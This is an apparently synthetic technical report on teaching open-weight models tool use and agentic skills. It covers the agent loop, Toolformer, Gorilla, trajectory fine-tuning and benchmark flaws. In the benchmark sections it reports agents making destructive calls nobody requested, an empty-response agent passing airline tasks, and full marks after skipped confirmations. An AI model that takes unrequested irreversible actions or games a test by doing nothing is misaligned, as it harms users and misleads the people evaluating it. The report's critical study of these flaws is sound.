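# Adding tool use and agentic skills to open-weight models by fine-tuning after release

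## Tools, agents and what a fine-tune has to teach

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot query a database, search the web or run a program on its own. It can, however, write a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments, which outside software then executes. An agent is a model that runs in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it signals that the task is done. Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so anyone can fine-tune it, which means training it further after release, to handle tools better. Researchers have published methods for this since 2023, when Toolformer trained a model to write single calls.

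### The agent loop

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks whether her bicycle lamp will arrive before Friday. The scaffold, the software around the model, puts her question into the model's input together with her customer number and descriptions of two tools:

```json
[{"name": "find_order",
  "description": "Find a customer's latest order for an item.",
  "parameters": {"customer_id": "integer", "item": "string"}},
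 {"name": "track_shipment",
  "description": "Give the expected delivery date of a shipment.",
  "parameters": {"shipment_id": "string"}}]
```

The model responds with a call instead of an answer:

```json
{"name": "find_order",
 "arguments": {"customer_id": 4471, "item": "bicycle lamp"}}
```

The scaffold parses this text, runs the function against the shop's database and appends the result to the model's input:

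```json
{"order_id": "5521", "shipment_id": "SH-8107", "status": "shipped"}
```

That does not answer the customer, but it supplies a shipment number, and the second call depends on it:

```json
{"name": "track_shipment", "arguments": {"shipment_id": "SH-8107"}}
```

The tool returns Wednesday 14 October. The model then writes a message telling the customer that the lamp should arrive on Wednesday, in time for her deadline. Since this message contains no tool call, the scaffold ends the loop. The record from the customer's question to the model's final message is called a trajectory.

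*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop. At each step, the model picks an action given the history so far. The action is either (d, u), which calls tool d with arguments u, or Finish(y), which ends the run with answer y. After a call, the environment returns feedback and moves to a new state, and the history grows by one entry. Stopping is therefore an action, and the model has to learn when to take it. A call can also change the environment for every later step. Both tools above only read the database, but a tool that cancels orders would change the shop's state, possibly permanently.

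### The skills involved

Even the lamp question requires several separate skills. The model has to choose the right tool, fill in the arguments, and write a call that the software can parse. It also has to avoid making a call when no tool fits. In tasks with several steps, it must use earlier results correctly, recover when a call fails, and stop at the right point.

Format is easier to get right than the number and content of calls, at least for models with some tool training. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on a new synthetic dataset and two earlier ones, ToolACE and APIGen. On 200 requests that each needed several calls, no model produced unparseable output more than 2% of the time. The ToolACE model made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 36% of the requests, compared with 10% for the model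 trained on the new data and 5.5% for the APIGen model. A further 7 to 10% of answers had the right number of calls but a wrong function name or, more typically, a wrong argument value.

Improving a model's other tool-use skills does not guarantee that it will learn when not to call a tool. The same comparison includes 240 requests for which none of the offered tools was suitable. The model trained on the new data made a call anyway 17 times, the ToolACE model 11 times and the APIGen model 6 times. When asked about traffic laws in Texas, for instance, the model trained on the new data called a tool for searching lawsuits. The benchmark *PluginEval* (2026) tests whether models hold back, using some requests where the model should avoid one particular tempting tool and others where it should not call any tool. It also splits argument errors into wrong times or dates, missing arguments and wrong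 values, which helps in deciding what training data to collect next.

Keeping track of earlier results is a separate difficulty in tasks with several steps. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) logs every call, argument and return value, which lets it attribute failures automatically. Calls to functions that do not exist made up at most 2.4% of any model's errors, but models often lost track of which values earlier calls had established. In the lamp example, a model making this mistake would pass the order number to `track_shipment` instead of the shipment number.

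There is less evidence on how agents recover from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR reviewed 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by a newer model. The newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating an action that had already failed. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information. Agents that don't stop in time also waste tokens. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) replayed the logged calls of 11 open models and found that surplus steps accounted for 2% to 28% of all input tokens.

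### Why many steps are harder than one

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and cannot repair a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At 95% accuracy per step, it finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99%, it finishes about 82% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the task length at which the success rate falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 50%, this gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore makes the feasible task about five times longer, so a fine-tune that improves single calls only slightly may matter a good deal to an agent.

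The formula is only a rough guide, because its assumptions fail in several ways. One is that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the models' histories to vary the number of wrong answers. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, a known effect of long inputs. The more errors they planted, the further accuracy fell. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length but remained sensitive to planted errors. Qwen3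 models that reason before answering were not affected by planted errors, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

But an agent that gets an error message can often recover by trying again, so a wrong step need not end the run. In that case, p^t underestimates the agent's chance of success.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes the overall pattern hard to read. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom decays. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR had measured a larger gap, a factor of four to six. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*,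 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and smaller when the rate falls as a task proceeds. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that such a curve cannot show what happens inside a task. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in half of its tasks and at 80% of steps in the other half. On average, it fails 10.5% of first steps. After 20 steps, nearly all runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the surviving runs fail at about 1.3% per step, though no task has become easier. Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish a real fall in the failure rate from this effect of mixing easy and hard tasks. Applied to METR's data, the method gives some evidence against a falling rate for five frontier models,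 but it relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and in a later version of the dataset the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. It is still unclear whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on.

### Training and prompting

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a smaller set of example outputs. For an agent, these are trajectories like the one about the lamp, often produced by a stronger "teacher" model. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example outputs. The model attempts the task, a verifier scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in well-scored attempts more likely. Xu and colleagues write the goal as maximising expected task reward minus λ times cost, where cost may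 include the number of calls, delay, fees or risk, and λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward.

Trajectories contain text that the agent did not write, such as the user's question and the tool results. Loss masking leaves this text in the model's input but excludes it from the training error:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for all others. Without the mask, the lamp trajectory would also train the model to write "Wednesday 14 October" instead of waiting for the tool to return it.

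A LoRA adapter reduces the resources needed for training by keeping each original weight matrix W fixed and learning a correction BA, the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices), this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A developer can try to improve tool use without changing the model's weights by describing the tools more carefully, adding worked examples to the prompt, or having the scaffold retrieve only the tool descriptions relevant to the request. This requires few resources and works with a new tool at once, but the extra text takes up room in the input on every run, and the model may ignore it. Kovalenko and Redchych added notes to BFCL's function descriptions marking which calls only read data and which are destructive, and found no measurable change in any of eight models.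 Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to check their own answers did not fully stop errors from building up, but that removing earlier turns from the input reduced the build-up. It is therefore worth checking whether a change to the scaffold is enough before training a model.

### What the main tests measure

Most papers on agent fine-tuning report scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the basic test parses a predicted call into a syntax tree and checks the tree without running the function, which lets the test scale to thousands of functions. Later versions added multi-turn conversations with simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. For these, the checker compares the state left by the model's calls with the state left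 by reference calls. According to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, version 4 gives 40% of the overall score to web search and memory tasks, 30% to multi-turn conversations, and the remaining 30% to single calls on two sets of functions and the detection of irrelevant tools. Overall scores from early versions are therefore not comparable with those from version 4.

The multi-turn checker has a weakness that matters for fine-tuning. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that it mostly ignores the calls themselves, so a model can post the same message several times or read the same inbox repeatedly without losing points, as long as the final state matches. The simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, so a model that stops to ask before deleting a file fails the turn. Of the 734 reference turns in the base category, 322 include a destructive call, none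 preceded by a confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych had earlier trained adapters to ask before destructive calls, and one lost about 1.5 points on the multi-turn tasks for doing so. The adapters also made two to four times as many extra write calls, which the leaderboard did not count. Counting such effects barely changes the order of the 11 open models they tested, but the leading model loses 14.5 points to destructive calls that nobody requested.

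AppWorld uses stricter grading. According to its paper, it simulates nine applications and checks the final database with unit tests that also catch unintended changes, so an agent can fail if it completes the task but damages something else along the way.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. It gives the agent a written company policy, tools that read and change a database, and a user played by another language model. The agent passes a task if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain the required information. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so each airline task is worth two percentage points of the airline score. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user can also call tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

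Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been 2%. The model must therefore have solved some tasks reliably and rarely solved others, a difference that the single-attempt average doesn't show.

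A high τ-bench score does not always mean that an agent is competent. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while the GPT-4o agent had scored 35%. Some tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. Training that only made a model more passive could therefore raise its airline score. Yao and colleagues themselves note that an agent can also receive full marks after acting without the confirmation the policy requires.

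SWE-bench Verified tests software engineering with 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI, which created the set in 2024, stopped reporting it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is roughly 82 problems, or one in six of the full set. Many tests demanded a specific implementation detail, such as a function name that the bug report never mentioned. The company also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or problem texts from memory, so they had seen at least some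 of the answers in training. Tests can also be too lenient, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong patches passed.

From here on, this report uses SWE-bench Verified scores only to compare training methods. When two methods use the same starting model and scaffold, both begin with whatever the model learned in pre-training. The comparison is still unreliable if one method's training data comes from the benchmark's repositories or from a teacher model that had already been trained on the fixes.

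### From untrained to trained open models

What a fine-tune has to teach depends on what the model could do at release, and that has changed a great deal. In a post hosted by Salesforce, the BFCL team recalls that in 2022 it could find no open model that called functions reliably without examples, so it trained its own. Most open models released in 2023 had little or no tool training. The change was still under way in mid-2024, when Yao and colleagues tested two open-weight models. One of them, Llama 3, was the only model in their comparison without built-in support for function calling.

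By 2025, developers of open models were doing the agent training themselves. Moonshot AI subtitled its Kimi K2 report "Open Agentic Intelligence", and Sinha and colleagues cite that report as an example of agents trained with rewards. Most open-weight models of 2026 ship with some training of this kind. Fine-tuning a 2023 model often had to start with the format of a tool call. Current models can usually produce that format already, so there is more room to improve how they use unfamiliar tools, complete long tasks and judge when not to act.

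## How Toolformer and Gorilla taught models to write single calls

GPT-J, an openly released language model with 6.7 billion parameters, had no tool training when it came out in 2021. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) taught it to use five tools without a dataset of human-written calls. The researchers, mostly at Meta, wrote a handful of examples per tool and had GPT-J generate the rest of its training data. Gorilla, which followed in May 2023, covered 1,645 functions and was trained on requests that a stronger model had written.

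### From web text to training data

Toolformer's tools were a question-answering system, a search engine for Wikipedia, a calculator, a calendar that returned the current date, and a system that translated phrases into English. The model writes each call in square brackets in the middle of ordinary text, as in this invented sentence:

`The choir has 48 members, of whom 36 (or [Calculator(36 / 48) → 0.75] 75%) sing in both concerts.`

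Everything outside the brackets is the original text. To produce many such sentences, Schick and colleagues started with CCNet, a cleaned collection of web pages. They gave GPT-J an instruction, a few passages with calls already inserted, and a new passage to annotate. GPT-J assigns a probability to opening a bracket at every position in the new passage. By default, the researchers kept up to five positions where this probability was above 5% and sampled up to five calls at each. Calls to the calculator and the translator were rare, so for these tools they dropped the 5% minimum and allowed 20 positions with ten calls each.

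Software then ran all the proposed calls. A tool could be a short script or another neural network, as long as it took text and returned text. For the calendar tool, the useful date was the day someone wrote the web page, so the researchers took it from the page's address. They discarded pages with no date in the address, which left about 18%.

### The filter

Many proposed calls are useless, and no human checked them. Toolformer instead keeps a call if its result makes the rest of the passage easier to predict. For a call at position i, the weighted loss is

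L(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens xⱼ from position i to the end of the passage, and z is whatever the researchers put in front of the passage. L(plus) is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L(minus) is the smaller of two losses, one with z empty and one with z containing the call but no result. The filter keeps the call if

L(minus) − L(plus) ≥ τ

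where τ is a threshold, 1.0 by default. The comparison with a bare call is needed because the wording of a question can itself hint at the answer, and the tool should get no credit for that. The call goes in front of the passage because GPT-J had not yet seen calls in mid-sentence, where they would have disrupted its predictions.

The weights make the filter favour calls placed just before the text they help with. A token t places after the call has raw weight max(0, 1 − 0.2t), so the first five tokens get 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and all later ones get zero. Dividing by their sum, 3, gives the final weights. The table applies them to the sentence about the choir, using invented losses.

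| Token after the call | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5/15 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| % | 4/15 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ) | 3/15 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| sing | 2/15 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| in | 1/15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted loss** | | **2.19** | **1.99** | **0.69** |

L(minus) is 1.99, the smaller of the first two totals, and L(plus) is 0.69. The difference is 1.30, so the filter keeps the call. Nearly all of the difference comes from the token "75", whose loss falls by 3.9 when the result is present. If that token had come fifth instead of first, the same reduction would have contributed only 3.9 × 1/15 = 0.26, and the filter would have removed the call.

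This test can pass calls that aren't sensible and reject ones that are. In examples from Schick and colleagues, a question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the text gives that length, scored 2.08. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, returned the chart history of a pop song and still scored 0.92. A calendar call before a mention of an Easter egg hunt scored only 0.33, although the researchers judged it useful. Both of these scores fall below 1.0, but the calendar call should have scored higher than the search. Schick and colleagues suggest that a few useless calls in the training data may help, since they discourage the model from trusting every result.

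At the default threshold, the filter left 60,974 examples with Wikipedia searches, 20,587 with calendar calls and 18,526 with calls to the question-answering system, but only 1,034 with translations and 994 with calculations. For the last two tools, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5, which raised the numbers to 3,156 for translation and 3,680 for the calculator. They processed more than a million documents to get those calculator examples.

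The last step was to insert the surviving calls and results into the passages and fine-tune GPT-J on them, with up to 25,000 examples per tool. Training took at most 2,000 steps on eight A100 graphics processors. It used the ordinary next-token objective, and the paper mentions no loss masking. The trained model generates text until it writes the arrow inside a call. Software then pauses generation, executes the call, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

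### What the tools added to GPT-J

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with the original GPT-J and with the original GPT-3, which is about 26 times larger and had no instruction training. They also ran Toolformer with its tool calls switched off, which separates the effect of the tools from that of the extra training. The prompts contained no worked examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

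| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA: SQuAD | 17.8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| LAMA: Google-RE | 4.9 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| LAMA: T-REx | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Maths: ASDiv | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Maths: SVAMP | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Maths: MAWPS | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Questions: WebQuestions | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
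| Questions: Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| Questions: TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

In the LAMA benchmark, a model completes a short statement with a missing fact, such as a date or a place. On its three subsets, Toolformer beat the best other GPT-J variant, which each time was Toolformer with its calls turned off, by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points. Its lead over GPT-3 was smaller, at 7.0, 4.5 and 13.7 points. Toolformer sent 98.1% of the statements to the question-answering system, which was itself a language model trained to look up and answer factual questions. The gain therefore shows that GPT-J had learned to pass on questions in a usable form, not that it had learned more facts.

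The most striking results were in mathematics, where Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9% of the short word problems and scored at least twice as high as GPT-3 on all three test sets. Some of the improvement over GPT-J remained with the calculator off, particularly on ASDiv, where Toolformer scored 14.8% and GPT-J scored 7.5%. Schick and colleagues suspect that the model had learned some arithmetic from the calls and results in its training data.

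GPT-3 stayed ahead of Toolformer on open-domain questions. The researchers had disabled the question-answering system because it would have made these tests trivial, so Toolformer relied on Wikipedia search. The search engine often returned poor matches, and the model could not rephrase a query or look at further results.

Toolformer did better with its translator than without it in all six languages of a multilingual test, but it did not consistently beat the original GPT-J, because fine-tuning on CCNet had made the model worse in some languages. With tool calls turned off, Toolformer predicted ordinary English text as well as a GPT-J fine-tuned on the same web pages without calls, so the calls in the training data did not make the model worse at this.

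The benefit of tools also depended on model size. Toolformer repeated the procedure with three of the tools on four GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The two smallest models scored about the same with and without tools, except that Wikipedia search helped somewhat. A clear benefit appeared only at around 775 million parameters. Larger models also answered more questions without tools, but even GPT-J still scored much higher with them.

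In Toolformer's main tests, the software opened a call whenever the opening bracket was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, even if another token was more likely. This qualifies Schick and colleagues' claim that the model decides for itself when to call a tool. Under the usual rule of taking the single most likely token, Toolformer made calls on 40.3% of T-REx statements and only 8.5% of WebQuestions. Its WebQuestions score was then 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% it reached without calls. However, under the usual rule, the model did better than average from memory on the examples where it made no call, so its choices gave some indication of what it knew. The looser rule lost this advantage.

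### Where Toolformer stops

Toolformer could not have answered the question about the bicycle lamp, because the second call needs a shipment number from the first. The researchers sampled the calls for each tool separately, so the training data contained no examples of one tool's output becoming another's input. At test time they also limited the model to one call per input, to keep it from calling tools endlessly without producing an answer.

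Toolformer could make only one call per question, and one of the paper's tests shows how this limited it. The test has questions about facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. The best approach would be to get the date from the calendar and then include it in a question to the question-answering system, but that takes two calls. Toolformer used the calendar on 0.2% of the questions. A second test has questions that need only one calendar call, such as which weekday it was 30 days ago. Toolformer scored 27.3% on that test, against 3.9% for GPT-J.

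The method also teaches a model little about handling errors. Because the filter removes most calls that fail or return something irrelevant, the training passages rarely show a bad result and never show a second attempt. Schick and colleagues add that small changes in wording could alter whether the model made a call, and that the method ignores how much computation a call takes. Adding a sixth tool would mean writing new examples, sampling and filtering again, and retraining the model. This is feasible for a tool like a calculator, but impractical for a library of functions that changes every month.

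### Gorilla and its 1,645 functions

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), from the University of California, Berkeley, and Microsoft Research, worked with such a library in *Gorilla*. They chose APIs that load machine-learning models from three public collections: Torch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Hugging Face. An API (application programming interface) is the documented set of functions through which one program uses another. If a user asks for a way to turn recorded speech into text, for example, the model has to write the line of Python that loads a suitable speech recogniser. Dozens of entries may do similar things under similar names, so the main difficulty is choosing one that exists and fits the request.

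The resulting dataset, APIBench, covers 94 entries from Torch Hub, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 925 from Hugging Face, where the researchers took the 20 most downloaded models in each task category. They converted each entry's documentation into a record with fields for its purpose, arguments, example code and reported performance.

Toolformer looks for places in existing text where a call would help, whereas Gorilla starts with a function and generates requests for it. The Gorilla researchers wrote 18 examples by hand, six per collection. For each function, they showed GPT-4 three of these and the function's documentation, and asked for realistic requests that the function would satisfy. They told GPT-4 not to name the function or hint at it. Ten requests per function gave 16,450 pairs. They note that an open model could have written the requests instead.

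The researchers turned each pair into a conversation with one request and one answer, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on these conversations for five passes over the data, again on eight A100s. They trained one version with only the request as input. For a second version, they added the documentation of the correct function to the request, introduced by a sentence telling the model to use it for reference. They called this second method retriever-aware training because, in use, a search program called a retriever would find the documentation and add it to the request.

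### Scoring a call by its syntax tree

Running the generated code would be the obvious test, but it is slow, requires the right software and hardware for every model, and can't easily establish whether the chosen model suits the request. Gorilla's evaluation therefore parses the code into a syntax tree, in which a function call is a node and its arguments are branches, and looks for a matching subtree among the functions in APIBench. Take this call:

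```python
torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)
```

The checker requires a match on the function `torch.hub.load`, the repository `pytorch/vision` and the model name `densenet121`. It ignores the optional argument `pretrained=True` and any differences in spacing or surrounding code.

This gives three possible outcomes. A call is correct if it matches the right function, an error if it matches another function in the database, and a hallucination, or invented API, if it matches nothing. The hallucination label is reliable only when the database is complete. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 models at the time, so a call to a real model outside the selected 925 would have counted as invented. For the Hugging Face collection, the researchers required a full match from Gorilla but checked only whether the other language models named the right task category.

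To validate the syntax-tree check, Patil, Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 of Gorilla's outputs by hand for the peer-reviewed 2024 version of the paper. The check and the human reviewers accepted the same 78 outputs, but only 72 of these ran successfully from start to finish. In the other six, the API call was right but something else failed, such as the supporting code Gorilla wrote around it. A high syntax-tree score therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole program works.

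### Accuracy with and without documentation

The table gives the results when the models saw only the request. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct calls and the second is the percentage of invented APIs.

| Model | Torch Hub | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 59.1 / 7.0 | 71.7 / 11.0 | 83.8 / 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.4 / 18.8 | 16.8 / 35.7 | 41.8 / 47.9 |
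| GPT-4 | 38.7 / 36.6 | 19.8 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 78.7 |
| Claude (first version) | 18.8 / 65.6 | 6.2 / 77.7 | 9.2 / 88.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0 / 100 | 0 / 97.6 | 0 / 100 |

Fine-tuning on about 16,000 synthetic examples took LLaMA-7B from inventing nearly every call to beating GPT-4 on all three collections. But the test measured memory as much as skill. The researchers split the data by request-function pair, holding out 10% of the pairs for Hugging Face and 20% for the other two collections. With ten requests per function, nearly every function in the test had probably appeared in training with a different request. Gorilla had therefore been trained on the names it needed, while GPT-4 had to recall them from pre-training.

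Two further comparisons support this reading. When every model received the correct documentation, Gorilla's advantage over GPT-3.5 almost vanished. Gorilla and GPT-3.5 scored 67.2% and 66.3% on Torch Hub, 91.3% and 89.7% on Hugging Face, and 94.2% and 95.0% on TensorFlow Hub. In the 2024 version of the paper, adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its score on TensorFlow Hub from 18.2% to 77.4% and brought it level with Gorilla on Torch Hub, at 75.8%. Gorilla kept a wide lead on Hugging Face. The exact margins are doubtful because Gorilla's scores on two of the collections differ between this comparison and the main results.

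The two versions of Gorilla depended on documentation in opposite ways. On Hugging Face, their accuracy was as follows:

| Documentation in the prompt | Trained without documentation | Trained with documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 0% |
| Found by keyword search | 11.3% | 17.0% |
| Found by OpenAI's text-similarity search | 28.1% | 47.5% |
| Correct function supplied | 45.6% | 91.3% |

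The version of Gorilla trained without documentation did worse when it was given any, even the correct entry. The version trained with documentation reached the highest accuracy of all when given the correct entry, but it failed completely when given none, and almost every call it then wrote was invented. It had learned to copy from the documentation and had apparently not memorized the functions. A real search program often finds the wrong entry, and Patil and colleagues concluded in 2023 that training without documentation might be preferable unless a good search program is available.

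The 2024 version makes a stronger claim for retriever-aware training. It says that seeing possibly wrong documentation next to the right answer teaches the model to judge whether retrieved text is relevant, and to fall back on its own knowledge if it isn't. The results give this little support, because the reported experiment used correct documentation in training, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 17.0% when keyword search supplied the reference text.

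### When the documentation changes

A model that reads documentation at run time should, in principle, keep working after an update without retraining. Patil and colleagues illustrated this with a request to remove the background from a photograph. Given documentation for a network called `fcn_resnet50`, Gorilla wrote a call to load it. When they changed the entry to `fcn_resnet101`, Gorilla wrote a call to load that network instead, and when they changed the repository from PyTorch's to NVIDIA's, the call used NVIDIA's.

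These are individual examples, and neither version of the paper measures accuracy over a set of updated functions. The 2024 version also describes a case where Gorilla ignored the retrieved entry. The entry named a ResNet-60, which had not appeared in its training, and the model loaded the familiar ResNet-50 instead. Patil and colleagues count this as sensible caution towards a doubtful document. It would have been the wrong response if ResNet-60 had been a new release, and nothing in the prompt would have allowed the model to distinguish a new release from an error.

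Documentation also contains facts that a user may care about, such as a model's accuracy. One test used requests for a Torch Hub model with a stated minimum accuracy. Without documentation, Gorilla met the requirement 47.9% of the time and both GPT models 43.7%. When given the correct documentation entry, Gorilla reached 67.6%, slightly behind GPT-3.5 at 69.0% and Claude at 69.7%.

### What later methods took from them

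Both systems' scores are now outdated. Toolformer's main baseline was a 2020 model without instruction training, and Gorilla's was the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Prompts now normally include tool descriptions, so a model no longer has to produce function names from memory.

Both papers' methods outlasted their models. Gorilla generated data by having a stronger model read a function's description and write requests for it, which became a common starting point for larger function-calling datasets. The same Berkeley group reused Gorilla's syntax-tree check in the single-call tests of BFCL. Toolformer contributed the practice of running the calls a model proposes and training only on the useful ones. Later work mostly changed the definition of "useful". Toolformer's measure, prediction loss, requires no labelled answers, but it rewards a call for helping the model predict the next few words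 of a web page, which is only loosely related to completing a task.

In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025), Luo, Gema and colleagues described a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had it answer trivia and school mathematics questions with known answers. They then trained the model on the attempts that ended in a correct answer. Unlike GPT-J, this model could call the tools from a description alone before any of this training.

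Training only on the correct attempts that used a tool made the model call tools far more often and answer less accurately. On the mathematics questions, the share of answers with a tool call rose from 7% to 75%, while accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model already knew most of the answers and that unnecessary or badly formed calls interfered with giving them. Training on all correct attempts, with or without tools, largely removed the loss of accuracy but also removed most of the tool calls on these questions.

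The clearest benefit came on PopQA, a held-out set of questions about obscure subjects. Accuracy rose from 31.6% without tools to 33.1% with tools in the prompt and 35.3% after training on the mixed data. A comparison model trained only on correct answers that involved no tools reached 33.6% on PopQA in the validation data, against 35.7% for the model trained on the mixture. The examples of tool use therefore seem to account for roughly two points.

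## Training on recorded multi-step trajectories

Toolformer and Gorilla did not train their models on examples in which one call depends on the result of another. The most direct way to supply such examples is to record a teacher model completing whole tasks and fine-tune a weaker "student" model on the recordings, which is a form of imitation learning. In October 2023, two papers applied this method to Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model of that year. Much of the later work concerns which parts of a recording the student should copy.

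### From a trajectory to a training example

A trajectory starts as a list of messages. A chat template, a small formatting program that comes with the model, joins these messages into a single sequence of tokens and adds markers that show who wrote each message and where it ends. Templates differ between model families, so the training data should use the same template as the scaffold that will later run the agent. Some formats have no separate role for tools and present tool results as user messages.

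Loss masking then determines which tokens the student learns to write. The table shows the masking for the bicycle lamp trajectory, with invented token counts.

| Part of the trajectory | Written by | Tokens | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions and customer number | Scaffold | 130 | No |
| Question about the lamp | Customer | 15 | No |
| Call to `find_order` | Agent | 30 | Yes |
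| Order and shipment numbers | Tool | 30 | No |
| Call to `track_shipment` | Agent | 25 | Yes |
| Delivery date | Tool | 10 | No |
| Final message to the customer | Agent | 20 | Yes |

Only 75 of the 260 tokens count toward the loss. They include the marker that ends each agent message, because the student has to learn where to stop writing. The other 185 tokens remain in the input, so the student still learns to choose the second call based on the first result.

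The mask follows from how a trajectory comes about. At step t, the agent writes a thought hₜ and an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ. The log-probability of the whole trajectory is therefore a sum of terms for the agent's choices and terms for the environment's responses. The student only has to supply the first kind, so training maximises

J = Σₜ [log π(hₜ | τ₁:ₜ₋₁) + log π(aₜ | τ₁:ₜ₋₁, hₜ)]

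where π is the student and τ₁:ₜ₋₁ is everything before step t, including the instructions. This is the masked loss from the first section with the sign reversed and the agent's tokens grouped by step.

### FireAct and the gain from 500 trajectories

In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer questions with a Google search tool. They tested the models mainly on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For training data, they collected 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories in the ReAct format, where each round consists of a thought, an action and an observation. They used these to train LoRA adapters for five open-weight models and to fine-tune GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference on 500 test questions.

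| Model | Prompted with examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.2 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.4 | 27.8 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 20.8 | 29.0 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 |

Llama-2-7B's score rose by 11.4 points, a relative gain of 77%, but the model still got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong. The fine-tuned 13B model scored higher than prompted GPT-3.5. No student model matched the teacher model, which scored 42.0% with the same kind of prompt. Each score has a standard error of about two points.

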